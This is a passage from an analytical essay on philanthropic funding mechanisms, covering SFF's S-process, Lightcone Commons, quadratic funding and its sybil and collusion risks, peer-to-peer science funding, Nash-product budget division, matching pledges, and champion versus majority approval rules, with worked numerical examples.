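| Both | 0 | 4 | 4 | 20 | 20 |

Hiding helps a recommender only if the other person is honest. If both hide, the project they both rate highest gets nothing, and each ends up with less than half of what honesty would have brought. A recommender who is sure the other will hide does better to be honest and pay for the project. Game theorists call this "chicken", after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Donors outside the S-process face the same problem whenever two of them like a charity and each waits for the other to fund it.

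Habryka's answer, as Mowshowitz reports it, is that the method is imperfect but works well enough for people who play honestly, and that anyone who games it will do so obviously, which defeats the purpose. Mowshowitz adds that SFF has been unusually good at getting everyone to cooperate and at shutting out those who don't. The example gives this some support. If the donor sees what B is doing and moves one of B's four steps to A, then X gets four steps, Y one and Z three. B's total is then 46.5, slightly less than B would have got by being honest, and B would lose far more by not being invited back.

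But B can be less obvious. If B values the first step to X at 7 instead of 9, and each further step at one less than the last, as before, all four of B's steps still go to Z. A donor who looked at B's curves would see a recommender who thinks well of X, though less well than A does, which could be an honest opinion. So the threat of exposure deters crude hiding better than slight understatement, which people can do without quite admitting it to themselves.

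Uncertainty about the final budgets also discourages such play, because B has to guess how much A will direct and how highly A really rates X. If the donor gave all eight steps to B at the last moment, a curve with X at zero would leave B's favourite project with nothing, and B's total would be less than half of what an honest curve would have produced.

It can make sense for recommenders to leave a project to a funder outside the round, and *SFF is very suboptimal* argues that they do this too little. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, is often happy for other AI safety donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and to support good projects that it won't. A recommender who gives one of those fully funded organisations a low value is acting much as B did, except that the other funder has agreed to pay. The simulation has curves only for people who take part,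 so recommenders have to know who else is likely to pay and lower their own figures to account for it. The essay argues that SFF's software doesn't make this information prominent and that SFF doesn't train recommenders to look for it.

### From $2 million to $63 million

The S-process began with small sums. The yearly totals below add up the rounds listed in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and the 2025 figure comes from the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*.

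| Year | Rounds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | One, in the last quarter | $2.0m |
| 2020 | Two | $5.4m |
| 2021 | Two | $19.4m |
| 2022 | Two | $18.1m |
| 2023 | Two | $42.3m |
| 2024 | One general, one for safety mechanisms in computer hardware | $24.0m |
| 2025 | One | $34.9m |

Growth was uneven. The 2023 total includes $9.6 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that used some of the same software, but even without that money the 2023 total was nearly as large as 2025's. Most of the recent money has gone to AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) reports that about $29 million of that year's $34.3 million in recommendations was for AI and about $2.5 million was for biosecurity, with the rest for other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting.

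Since the second half of 2022, every completed round in SFF's announcements has given away more than the top of its published estimate. The first round of 2023 distributed $21 million against an estimate of $10 million, and the 2025 round recommended $34.3 million against an estimate of $10–20 million. SFF publishes these estimates before recommenders have read the applications, and the donor sets the budget after seeing their recommendations. This suggests that Tallinn has usually found more that he wanted to fund than he expected, although SFF may also have kept its estimates cautious to avoid disappointing applicants.

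In 2025, twelve recommenders worked for Tallinn in three *tracks*, groups that judged the same pool of applications with different aims. Six were in the Main Track, which had the broadest scope. Three were in the Freedom Track, for projects that use AI to protect liberties such as free speech and privacy, or that stop governments and companies from using it to concentrate power. The other three were in the Fairness Track, for projects that spread the benefits of AI more widely, resist monopolies in its development or give poorer countries more say in how it is governed. Applicants could flag their proposals for the Freedom or Fairness Track.

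A track mainly determines who sits on the panel, and the donor's curves then determine how much influence those people have. Recommenders often funded work outside their own track, and those in the Freedom Track directed $14.0 million, although SFF had estimated $2–4 million. The same round also used pledges to match outside donations, which were new that year, and a simulated recommender that averaged everybody's curves.

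SFF planned to distribute a total of $14–28 million across the three tracks in 2026, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. It also planned separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, such as research on raising human intelligence. Each of these rounds would have $2–4 million and its own expert recommenders, and SFF expected to announce the recommendations by the end of November. It hoped these rounds would fund kinds of work that earlier rounds had seldom supported.

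In the main round, Tallinn and Moskovitz together made $63.1 million in grants, more than twice the top of the estimate. The announcement had named only Tallinn as a donor.

The organisers influenced the result before the donors did. *SFF is very suboptimal* describes confusing new eligibility rules, some of them intended to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share. Even a high curve cannot help an applicant whom the organisers exclude, and in 2026 they excluded some whom recommenders had backed.

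### Two hundred applications in thirty hours

SFF told recommenders in 2026 that they would need to spend only 30 hours. If all twelve had kept to that, they would have directed about $175,000 per hour of work, but many spent longer. Mowshowitz says that he has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times as many, and that he still felt short of time in a round where he already knew the process and many of the applicants.

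The round had about 200 proposals, up from about 120 in 2025. *SFF is very suboptimal* says recommenders had an hour to glance at the top of each application and score their interest in it from 0 to 4, which is about 18 seconds per application. The essay's author does not think they read any application in full, and says that colleagues often worked from AI summaries. Recommenders who worked longer tended to get larger budgets, which gave them a reason to continue past 30 hours.

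The company that runs SFF replied that recommenders had to skim all 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide up the deeper investigations among themselves. This is more manageable, but 50 opinions in 30 hours leaves at most 36 minutes for each, before subtracting time for meetings, skimming and learning the software. The company also admitted that its software sometimes had bugs. After the author complained of lost work, it checked the edit log and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost part of their text.

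These problems matter more in the S-process than on an ordinary committee, where a member who has barely read a proposal can keep quiet while others discuss it. A hastily drawn curve enters the calculation with the same precision as one that took a day, unless the donor or a colleague notices that it is poor. Discussion is supposed to catch such errors, but with 200 applications, most curves will get little scrutiny.

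The essay's author still guessed that the grants delivered more than half the value that a better system could have got from the same budget, and thought SFF did much more good than harm. The author guessed this before the donors had settled the 2026 grants, relying partly on past rounds. Another recommender in the same round endorsed the criticism in full. Mowshowitz found the specific complaints valid but remained positive overall. He thought the tools and funding opportunities had improved, and he would have been happy to see his choices get far more money than the round had.

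Applicants complained about the wait. They applied by 22 April, and SFF expected to announce recommendations in September, with the money to follow by the end of the year. SFF's fast speculation grants provided more than $8 million in April and May, but a project that needed a full year's funding before it could hire anyone might have to wait for the main round.

### Splitting the bill at Lightcone Commons

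*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) presents a version of the S-process open to many donors at once. Anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year can join, bring their own recommenders, and see the applications and almost all of the evaluations before committing any money. Recommenders submit a *funding order*, which states which project they would fund first, up to what amount, and where the money would go next. Donors also submit a funding order, which can include recommenders as well as projects.

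When several donors want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to the total each is giving away. Habryka's example is a project that one donor wants to fund up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone. If the first donor is giving away $9 million and the second $1 million, the first pays $90,000 of the shared part and the second pays $10,000. Recommenders who back the same project split its cost in the same way, in proportion to the budgets donors have given them. Habryka advises recommenders to make their funding orders considerably longer than their own budgets would cover, because others will pay for part of what they choose.

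In the worked example, A paid for three of X's steps and B for two, because A preferred X for longer. Under Habryka's rule, they would pay equal shares up to the amount both wanted, since their budgets are equal. The keener donor would no longer pay more of the shared part, but a donor who claimed no interest in a project would still pay nothing towards it. With the $9 million and $1 million donors, either could save 1% of their budget on the first $100,000 by hiding their interest and letting the other fund it. In dollars, the larger donor's silence would cost the other donor nine times as much as the smaller donor's would.

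The rules for closing a round make last-minute tricks harder. If one donor changes their budget or funding order, all the others get a chance to respond, and the round closes only when everyone has approved their own final grants. If donors keep responding to each other's changes without settling, Habryka will look for a compromise or remove a donor. Donors have two months to pay after locking in their grants. Anyone who fails to pay can never take part again, and the organisers try to find a replacement. Donors cannot veto one another's grants, so two donors who disagree strongly about most things can still share the cost of the few projects they both like.

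By default, every donor and recommender can see every funding order. This makes it easier to spot someone who praises a project in discussion but leaves it out of their order. It also shows a recommender how much others plan to spend on a project, which B would need to know to hold back safely. Habryka is relying on reputation to outweigh this, as SFF does, but a growing platform will have more donors and recommenders who don't know one another.

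Habryka has removed much of what overloaded the SFF panel. Recommenders don't have to attend meetings or look at every application, and there are no special tracks. Applications have only four required sections. Applicants no longer need a speculation grant to compete on equal terms, and matching pledges get no special treatment. He still expects new recommenders to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 in each quarterly round, which over a year is well above SFF's official 30. But they can keep updating one set of opinions instead of starting again each year.

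Recommenders on the new platform can skip applications. Mowshowitz plans to ignore most of those outside his main interests, which should improve his judgements on the rest. But a project in a field that no recommender follows may get no money simply because none of them has looked at it. At SFF, by Habryka's understanding, at least one recommender investigated every application. Lightcone staff read each application to the new platform when it arrives and give it ratings of one to five stars, and busy recommenders may well use these to decide what to read. One commenter on the announcement asked whether the staff's own criteria would determine where a significant part of the money goes.

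Donors can also choose how much work to do. Habryka estimates that someone who brings a trusted recommender could finish in two or three hours. He estimates about 10 hours for a donor who knows none of the recommenders and needs to read their evaluations and watch their debates, and about 50 for one who wants to choose projects directly. The first group of recommenders included Mowshowitz, Habryka himself, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Yafah Edelman of the research organisation Epoch AI. Several of them have known one another for years, so a donor who spreads money among them may get less variety of opinion than from the same number of strangers.

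For the first round, Habryka expected donors to give $15–25 million. Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others gave the same amount. The other pledges were about $5 million from Moskovitz, at least $5 million from two anonymous donors combined, about $2 million each from the LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, and about $300,000 from two individuals combined. These came to at least $14.3 million, so Tallinn's condition would still have been met if the LTFF had dropped out when it closed in August, but not if Moskovitz had withdrawn as well. Habryka called the list tentative because donors could leave at any time before the lock-in.

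Applications closed on 23 August and recommendations were due by about 23 October 2026, but a web search found no list of them. The only hint of the round's size is an estimate in Manifund's funder directory that Lightcone Commons will give $45 million in 2026. Habryka had scheduled only one round to finish that year, and the next recommendations were due around 23 January 2027. Either the first round grew to about twice the size he expected, or the $45 million includes later rounds or the fast grants that some donors let individuals make on their own.

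## Could a wider crowd decide by formula?

SFF's main rounds in 2025 and 2026 each relied on twelve recommenders, few enough for a donor to study how each one reasoned. A donor who wants hundreds of people to influence her grants can't do that, so she needs a formula that works with very little information from each person, such as the size of a donation or a list of projects they like.

The best-known formula of this kind is *quadratic funding*, which rewards projects more for the number of their donors than for the size of the donations. *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, 2018) proposed it for sponsors who have money but don't know which projects deserve it.

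### Why a hundred small donations count for more than one large one

People donate to projects they like, and the sponsor tops up the donations. If the donors to a project give *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project receives

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + … + √*c*ₙ)².

If 100 people give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project receives $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one person gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project receives $100, so the sponsor pays nothing.

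This generosity towards small donors is meant to counter free-riding. Suppose 100 people would use a piece of free software, and each gets a benefit worth 2√*F* dollars when the project has *F* dollars. A user who cares only about her own benefit stops giving once the project has $1, because another dollar would bring her less than a dollar of benefit. Everybody then waits for somebody else to pay, even though another dollar would bring the 100 users about $83 of benefit in total. If everyone's benefit is counted, the project should grow to $10,000, where another dollar is worth one cent to each user and $1 in total.

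Under quadratic funding, selfish users reach exactly this amount. When all 100 users have given $1 each, a user who adds one more cent raises the project's funding by about $1. That dollar is worth one cent to her, which is what she paid, so she has no reason to give more or less. In general, each donor gives until her benefit from the project's next dollar equals the square root of her donation divided by the sum of the square roots of all donations. These fractions add up to one, so the next dollar is worth $1 to the donors combined.

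The proof needs strong assumptions. It assumes that each donor cares only about her own benefit, knows how large it is and decides independently of the others. Each extra dollar must help a project, but less than the one before, and one project's funding must not change the value of another. The proof also assumes that the organisers can verify that each donor is a separate, real person, that someone pays the match however large it becomes, and that donors don't give less to keep the bill down.

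Donors to AI safety don't fit the first assumption well, because most of them give for other people's sake. If each of the 100 users counted everybody's benefit instead of only her own, ordinary donations would bring the project to $10,000 without a sponsor. Under quadratic funding, each user would want to give $10,000, and the formula would award the project $100 million. The formula corrects for a lack of common purpose, so it overfunds projects when donors already share one. Buterin and colleagues recognise this general problem.

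### What a fixed budget changes

A match that grows with the square of the number of donors soon exceeds any sponsor's budget, so *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) treats a limited pool as the normal case. Buterin and colleagues handle this by giving each project a fraction α of the quadratic amount, plus 1 − α times the plain sum of its donations. With α at 0.1, the project with the 100 donors of $1 would receive $1,090 instead of $10,000. The sponsor can lower α until the total fits her budget.

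Projects then get too little. With α at 0.1 and many donors to each project, funding stops when another dollar would still produce about $10 of benefit. However, it stops at about the same point for every project, so the sponsor couldn't do much better by moving money from one to another. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022) studies a variant that distributes only the matching pool and argues that it too divides limited money in the best way. So the formula can still divide a fixed budget well among projects, though this depends on the assumptions about donors.

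### One person with a hundred names

The formula is easy to cheat. Someone who donates $100 to her own project gets no match. If she opens 100 accounts under false names and gives $1 from each, the project receives $10,000.

A low α makes this less profitable but doesn't prevent it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that with α at 0.1, someone posing as 20 donors doubles her money, and that the fraud is profitable only with more than ten identities. But they count only the quadratic part of the formula. The other part returns 90% of what she gave, so with 20 identities she would get back almost three times her money, and even two would make a small profit.

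Real people can also collude. In another example from Buterin and colleagues, 100 people give $1,000 each to a project they control, which brings in $1 million, and share it equally, for a profit of $9,000 each. A member who secretly gives nothing still receives $9,801, which is more than the others' profit. If everyone reasons like this, the scheme fails, unless the members can check who paid and punish those who didn't. A group of friends or colleagues can often do that. Buterin and colleagues call this "a bit of a paradox", since quadratic funding is supposed to build communities but works safely only where donors don't already have strong ties.

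They recommend identity checks first, because without them the first fraudster could empty the pool. They also suggest auditing small groups that attract large matches, with penalties much larger than the sums stolen. A third possibility is to let people pay to reduce a project's funding, so that anyone who notices a fraud can act against it. But people could also use this to attack honest projects they dislike.

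An organiser can also reduce the match for donors who seem to act together. The match on a project is the sum of a separate amount for every pair of donors, which is 2√(*ab*) for two people who give *a* and *b*. A hundred donors of $1 form 4,950 pairs at $2 each, which gives the $9,900. The organiser could cap what any one pair brings in over the whole round, or discount the match for pairs who keep supporting the same projects. Even a 90% discount would turn the fraudster's $100 into $1,090. It would also reduce the match for honest people with similar opinions, because two researchers who back the same three projects because they both know the field look much like one person with two accounts.

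### What happened when Manifund tried it

Manifund ran a quadratic funding round in August and September 2024 with $200,000 from an anonymous donor. Half was for participants to donate and half was the matching pool. The round supported projects in the effective altruism community, such as local groups, conferences, courses and podcasts, some of them on AI safety. Manifund offered every participant $100, plus $100 for each of seven signs of involvement, such as organising a local group, working full-time at an effective altruism organisation or having pledged to give away 10% of their income (*Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, 2024).

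The most involved people could therefore direct $800, eight times as much as a newcomer. Manifund added up the square roots of the donations to each project, then divided the pool in proportion to the squares of these sums. Taking square roots reduced the advantage of the most involved people, because an $800 donation added only 2.8 times as much to a project's sum as a $100 donation. The table applies this rule to three imaginary projects that each raise $1,000 and share a pool of $100,000.

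| Donations to the project | Square of the sum of square roots | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people give $10 each | 100,000 | $90,090 |
| 10 people give $100 each | 10,000 | $9,009 |
| One person gives $1,000 | 1,000 | $901 |

The pool is fixed, so each project's gain is a loss for the others. The proof also relies on people giving their own money, because the amount they give up then shows how much a project is worth to them. Most participants in this round were giving away the donor's money, so their donations could show only which projects they preferred, which makes the round closer to a vote.

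Manifund's *EA Community Choice* lists 340 participants and 79 grants. If the participants' half of the money was all distributed, they averaged about $290 each, and the average match was about $1,270 per grant. The participants' money ran out early, and *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative* describes a couple who distributed $600 together because none was left when the second tried to claim. They took notes on most of the projects and thought the round showed that the community had a lot of useful knowledge that funders weren't using.

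Some of the matches were tiny. Manifund recorded payments of $2,566 to the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, $735 to a forecasting tool, $197 to a biosecurity course, $107 to a group in Latvia, $96 to a project testing messages about AI risks and $29 to one on charity evaluation. These are only some of the payments, so they don't show which project received the most, but they fit the formula, which should reward projects that many people know. 80,000 Hours is the kind of established organisation that Manifund advises its regrantors to leave to foundations.

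Some people complained before the money went out. One organiser worried that groups would be accepting money from an unknown donor less than two years after FTX collapsed. He read Manifund's public board notes and found a recent shortfall of $42,789 and apparently no independent oversight by the board. Others replied that a group expecting $5,000 or $10,000 wouldn't normally investigate a donor, and one described the donor as a committed effective altruist who had been in the community for a while. Another commenter asked what would stop somebody from opening 100 accounts. Manifund planned to rely mostly on what people said about themselves and to check quickly that they existed. It reasoned that the sums were small, that nobody could withdraw the money for themselves and that it could change the rules if it saw abuse. Participants could fund projects they worked on if they disclosed it.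 These precautions may be enough to protect $200,000 among people who mostly trust one another, but they would be weak protection for SFF's $63 million.

Manifund asked participants to reward projects for the value they had already got from them. This suits the theory, because people know whether a conference or podcast helped them. The same crowd would find it much harder to judge what an unfinished interpretability project is worth. Manifund invited donors to sponsor similar rounds on other subjects, such as "technical AI safety projects". Regranting is supposed to find good projects that few people understand, but in such a round, a project that only three experts understood would get three donors, however good it was.

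The crowd also decides which causes get funded. In the EA Forum's annual donation election, voters rank charities and the money goes to the top three. According to *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024), 485 people voted, and the winners were the research organisation Rethink Priorities and two animal welfare charities. A donor who wants to fund AI safety this way would have to limit the candidates or the voters, and so make some of the most important choices herself.

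Quadratic funding is more common in cryptocurrency, where Manifund says Gitcoin Grants has had some success. The sums can be small there too. Giveth's *GIV-a-Palooza Round Results & Wrap-up* (2024) reports a pool worth about $25,000 for 106 eligible projects, an average of less than $240 each. An applicant who spends a day on publicity to get an average share may do better by applying to a regrantor.

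### Researchers who fund one another

A donor could instead limit the crowd to people who do the work. *An efficient system to fund science* (Bollen, Crandall and colleagues, 2016) proposed abolishing applications and giving every scientist an equal sum each year. Each scientist would have to give a fixed fraction of everything they received, including money from other scientists, to colleagues of their choice.

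Let *B* be the equal sum and *f* the fraction that everyone passes on. If *R*ⱼ is what scientist *j* received this year and *w*ⱼᵢ is the share of *j*'s donations that goes to scientist *i*, then next year *i* receives

*B* + *f* × (*w*₁ᵢ*R*₁ + *w*₂ᵢ*R*₂ + … + *w*ₙᵢ*R*ₙ).

Nobody can donate to themselves. Suppose three scientists each get $100,000 a year and pass on half of what they receive. Ana and Chloe each pass their half to Ben, who splits his equally between them.

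| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives in year 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Receives in year 2 | $125,000 | $200,000 | $125,000 |
| Receives in year 3 | $150,000 | $225,000 | $150,000 |
| Receives in the long run | $167,000 | $267,000 | $167,000 |
| Keeps in the long run | $83,000 | $133,000 | $83,000 |

In the long run, the three keep $300,000 a year between them, which is what the funder pays in. Ben keeps the most and also directs the most money to others, so scientists whom their colleagues trust become the most powerful funders. The larger the fraction that scientists must give away, the more unequal the results can be. A scientist whom nobody supports still keeps $50,000 a year if the fraction is one half, but only $10,000 if it is 90%.

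The scheme's main attraction is that it would save time. In 2010 alone, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) asked more than 15,000 scientists to review 55,542 proposals, according to *Collective allocation of science funding*, an earlier paper on the same scheme. The researchers simulated where the money would go using data on 37 million articles and 770 million citations, assuming that scientists would fund the people they cite. The simulated funding pattern resembled that of the NSF and the National Institutes of Health.

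This is evidence that the system could produce a familiar spread of large and small grants at a lower cost, but not that the grants would be better. A donor who thinks conventional funders overlook unusual work should find the resemblance discouraging. People might also choose differently with real money, because citing a colleague is free, while sending them $50,000 leaves less for someone else. Bollen and colleagues base their case on the simulation, not on a trial in which a funder let scientists pass on its grants.

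Science (2013) quoted a critic who thought that scientists "aren't really equipped to be a funding agency", and reported that Bollen accepted the need for safeguards against rewarding friends and punishing enemies. Under the recursion, two scientists who pass all their donations to each other each keep $100,000 a year, which is the average, even if nobody else thinks their work is any good. Bollen and colleagues would forbid donations that involve a conflict of interest and keep donors anonymous. Anonymity makes a secret pact harder to enforce, because neither scientist can be sure the other paid, but it also stops colleagues from noticing the pact.

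In AI safety, the funder would also have to decide who counts as a researcher. Each member would receive $100,000 a year and keep half of it, so many people would want to join. Whoever controlled admission would hold much of the power that the scheme is supposed to spread.

### What a rule can promise donors

Quadratic funding relies on a sponsor, and peer-to-peer allocation gives everyone money to distribute. A third group of proposals is for people who already have money to give and want to coordinate, like the donors to Lightcone Commons. Suppose one donor likes projects X and Y, another likes Y and Z, and each has $100,000. If both split their money equally, X gets $50,000, Y gets $100,000 and Z gets $50,000, so each donor sees $150,000 go to projects she likes. If both give everything to Y, the full $200,000 goes to a project they both like.

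*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) recommends the *Nash product rule* for finding such improvements. Each donor states how much she values a dollar to each project. For each possible set of grants, the software calculates the total value to each donor, raises that total to the power of her contribution, and multiplies the results together. It then chooses the set with the largest product. The paper mentions Open Philanthropy among the intended users. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had asked academics for ways to combine its staff's opinions and to coordinate the giving of different foundations.

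The rule is *efficient*, meaning that no other set of grants would be better for one donor without being worse for another. It also directs each donor's money only to projects she finds acceptable. If she adds $1,000, the total going to those projects rises by at least $1,000.

This last guarantee is weaker than it may seem. In an example from the paper, scaled up here, two donors contribute $1 million each. The first likes only project A. The second likes both A and B but values a dollar to B three times as much as a dollar to A. The Nash rule gives A $1.5 million and B $0.5 million, so the second donor's value is 1.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 3. If she had instead given her $1 million directly to B while the first donor funded A, it would have been 1 + 3 × 1 = 4. Brandl and colleagues prove that no efficient rule can always make joining at least as good as giving directly to one's favourite project.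 Donors with strong favourites may therefore stay away, and such donors could be common in a field where people hope for rare outstanding successes.

A recommender in the S-process can also gain by hiding an interest in a project that others will pay for. The Nash rule has the same weakness. Suppose four donors have $100,000 each. Each approves or disapproves of each project and wants as much money as possible to go to the projects she approves of. If all four are honest, the rule gives X and Z $200,000 each and Y nothing. If the third donor, who approves of X and Y, claims to approve of only Y, X gets $100,000 and Y and Z get $150,000 each. The projects she approves of then get $250,000 in total instead of $200,000.

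| Donor | Really approves of | Money to those projects if all are honest | If the third donor hides her interest in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| Second | Y and Z | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Third | X and Y | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Fourth | Z | $200,000 | $150,000 |

Better software cannot remove this problem. *Approximate Strategyproofness in Approval-based Budget Division* (Aziz, Lederer and Vollen, 2026) builds on an earlier theorem about donors who approve or disapprove of projects in this way. According to the theorem, if a rule is efficient and always gives some money to at least one of each donor's approved projects, a donor can sometimes gain by lying. Asking donors for more detailed opinions doesn't avoid the theorem, because the rule must still handle the simple case where they only approve or disapprove.

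Aziz and colleagues therefore ask how much a donor can gain by lying. Under the Nash rule, lying can at most double the value a donor gets, even when donors report curves on which each additional dollar matters less, as SFF's recommenders do. The table compares the Nash rule with three others, using results that Aziz and colleagues proved or collected.

| Rule | Gain from lying | Efficient? | What it guarantees donors |
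|---|---|---|---|
| Give everything to the most popular project | None | Yes | Nothing for donors in a minority |
| Give each donor's money to the most popular project she approves of | None | No | Each group's share of the money goes to projects its members like |
| Make the worst-off donor as well off as possible, then the next | Can grow with the number of projects | Yes | Each donor gets at least her individual share |
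| Nash product | At most double | Yes | Groups that agree on a project do well on average, in line with their size |

They also prove that no rule with the Nash rule's guarantee to groups can put a tighter limit on the gain from lying. In their simulations, somebody could gain by lying under the Nash rule in almost every case, but never by much. Lying well also requires a good guess at what others will report, so many donors may not bother. This gives a donor some reason to accept a rule that people can manipulate, especially when she knows the participants. *Fair mixing* (2017) calls the second and fourth rules in the table especially desirable where protecting minorities and encouraging participation are important. A donor choosing between those two rules has to decide whether she minds dishonesty or waste more.

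Donors can safely be honest about their preferences if those preferences take a different form. *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023) considers donors who care most about whichever of their chosen charities has the least money. Suppose one donor has $900 and supports charities A, B and C, while another has $100 and supports C and D. If each splits her money equally, C gets $350 and D gets $50. The second donor would rather give all her money to D, since the first is already paying for C. The paper's rule therefore gives A, B and C $300 each and D $100. With donors like these, the rule is efficient, and no individual or group can gain by lying. The donors also don't need a central organiser. If they give repeatedly, each responding to what the others last gave, the totals approach the same result.

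These preferences make sense for someone supporting ten food banks, who wants none of them to run out. They don't fit a donor who thinks one AI safety project may be worth more than the next twenty combined. She wants that project to get as much as it can use and may not care whether the weakest project on her list gets anything. The guarantee of honesty depends on donors wanting balance, so it doesn't apply to her.

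### Matching pledges at SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lets outsiders influence its grants in a more limited way. An applicant can ask for part of its money as a *matching pledge*, which SFF's donor pays only as other people donate. Recommenders and the donor still set the maximum, so outsiders cannot bring in SFF money for a project the panel rejected. In *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, SFF lists greater independence for grantees among the aims and says it wants to defer to other donors "to some extent" on how much a project should get.

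The applicant chooses a rate between 0.25 and 4. At 0.25, the donor pays 25 cents for each dollar that the applicant raises elsewhere, and at 4 it pays $4. Unlike in quadratic funding, the match depends only on the total raised, so a hundred people who give $1,000 each attract the same match as one foundation that gives $100,000. Nobody can therefore increase the match by splitting a donation between false names.

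In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, 29 matching pledges came to $8.83 million, about a quarter of all the money recommended. Of these, 22 offered $1 for each dollar the recipient raised elsewhere. To collect every pledge in full, the recipients would have to raise about $15.4 million elsewhere. Four organisations that chose the lowest matching rate account for $9.1 million of this. One of them, the Centre for the Governance of AI, has to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000.

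Organisations accept such demanding terms because SFF's software favours projects that do. It first calculates what a project would get without matching and how much recommenders value that money. It then adds the expected outside donations and calculates the value again. It divides the second value by the first to get a multiplier, applies this to every recommender's curve for the project, and recalculates all the grants.

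A matching pledge can greatly increase a project's recommendation. Suppose the project from the earlier example, whose first dollar is worth 10 to a recommender and which can use $200,000, would get $40,000 without matching. If it asks for its first $40,000 as a pledge at a rate of 1, and SFF expects it to raise all the outside money, the multiplier is about 1.8 and its recommendation rises to $110,000. At a rate of 0.25, the multiplier is about 2.8 and the recommendation is about $142,000. In both cases, only the first $40,000 depends on outside donations. These figures assume that no other applicant asks for a pledge. If many do, they compete and each gains less.

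The multiplier is justified only if the pledge attracts money that the project wouldn't otherwise have received. SFF's rules don't require this. Any donation that arrives between the pledge's announcement and the deadline counts, even if the donor promised it earlier or has never heard of the pledge. It can come from a foundation that supports the organisation every year, unless the applicant chooses to exclude that foundation. An organisation with a reliable large funder can therefore choose the lowest rate, receive the biggest boost and collect its pledge without finding a new donor. A new project with no other supporters gets less from the scheme, although it may need SFF's money more.

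## Should one enthusiast be enough to fund a project?

SFF's software favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, and a regrantor can fund a project that every other regrantor would turn down. Both use a *champion rule*, under which one strong supporter is enough. A *consensus rule* requires a majority, a high average score or unanimity.

In *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986) compared organisations they called polyarchies, in which any one judge can approve a project, with hierarchies, in which every judge must. Judges make mistakes in both. A polyarchy tends to let bad projects through, because a proposal that one judge rejects can succeed with the next, while a hierarchy tends to turn good ones away. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) added committees, which can require any number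 of votes between one and all.

### Five judges and a thousand proposals

Suppose five judges read 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are good. Each judge approves a good project with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.2, and their mistakes are independent.

| Votes needed | Good projects that pass (of 100) | Bad projects that pass (of 900) | Good projects as a share of those that pass |
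|---|---|---|---|
| One | 99 | 605 | 14% |
| Two | 91 | 236 | 28% |
| Three (a majority) | 68 | 52 | 57% |
| Four | 34 | 6 | 85% |
| Five (unanimity) | 8 | fewer than 1 | 96% |

If one vote is enough to fund a project, 99% of good projects pass, but so do 67% of bad ones. Under a majority rule, 68% of good projects and 6% of bad ones pass. The one-vote rule therefore misses far fewer good projects, but a much smaller share of the projects it funds are good.

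Compared with a majority rule, the champion rule adds about 31 good projects and 553 bad ones, or 18 bad projects for each good one. Most of the extra good projects come from lowering the requirement from three votes to two, which adds eight bad projects for each good one. Lowering it from two to one adds 48 bad projects for each good one. If every grant costs $100,000 and a bad project achieves nothing, the donor should accept two votes when a good project is worth more than $900,000 to her, and one vote only when it is worth more than $4.9 million. Donors who expect a few grants to produce most of the benefit may well think a good project is worth that much. Others should probably require two votes.

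The champion rule also takes more of the judges' time when most proposals are bad. If the judges read one after another and stop as soon as the result is certain, they need about 3.2 readings per proposal under the champion rule and about 1.4 under unanimity, where a single refusal is enough to reject a proposal. Regranting shifts some of this work to applicants, who can take a rejected idea to one regrantor after another.

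All these figures assume that the judges make their mistakes independently. If the five judges had the same training and read the same blogs, so that they always agreed, every rule would pass the same 60 good projects and 180 bad ones. The choice of rule would then make no difference to the donor, and five judges would be no better than one.

### What a fixed budget changes

A donor who follows the champion rule in this example has to fund 704 projects, at a cost of $70 million. Suppose she has $5 million, enough for 50. If she picks 50 at random from the projects with at least one vote, she gets about 7 good ones. If she picks from those with a majority, she gets about 28, and if she picks the 50 with the most votes, she gets about 38. With a fixed budget, every bad project she funds takes the place of another one, so she wants the highest hit rate she can get, however valuable each hit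 is.

The donor could instead give each judge enough money for ten grants. If the judges choose at random among the projects they approve of, about a quarter of their 50 grants go to good projects. This is still much worse than a majority vote.

But a judge who approves of 240 projects and can make only ten grants will pick her favourites rather than choose at random, and these may be much better than the rest. Suppose each judge is thrilled by 12% of good projects and only 0.2% of bad ones. If the donor funds 50 of the projects that thrilled at least one judge, about 42 will be good, compared with 38 if she counts votes. One thrilled judge is then stronger evidence than three ordinary approvals. If judges are instead thrilled by 2% of bad projects, fewer than half of those 50 grants will go to good ones, and the donor should count votes.

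A champion rule with a fixed budget assumes that people's strongest enthusiasms are unusually reliable. A committee could also record how strongly its members feel, but if it averages their scores, four lukewarm members can outweigh one who is thrilled.

### How venture capital firms vote

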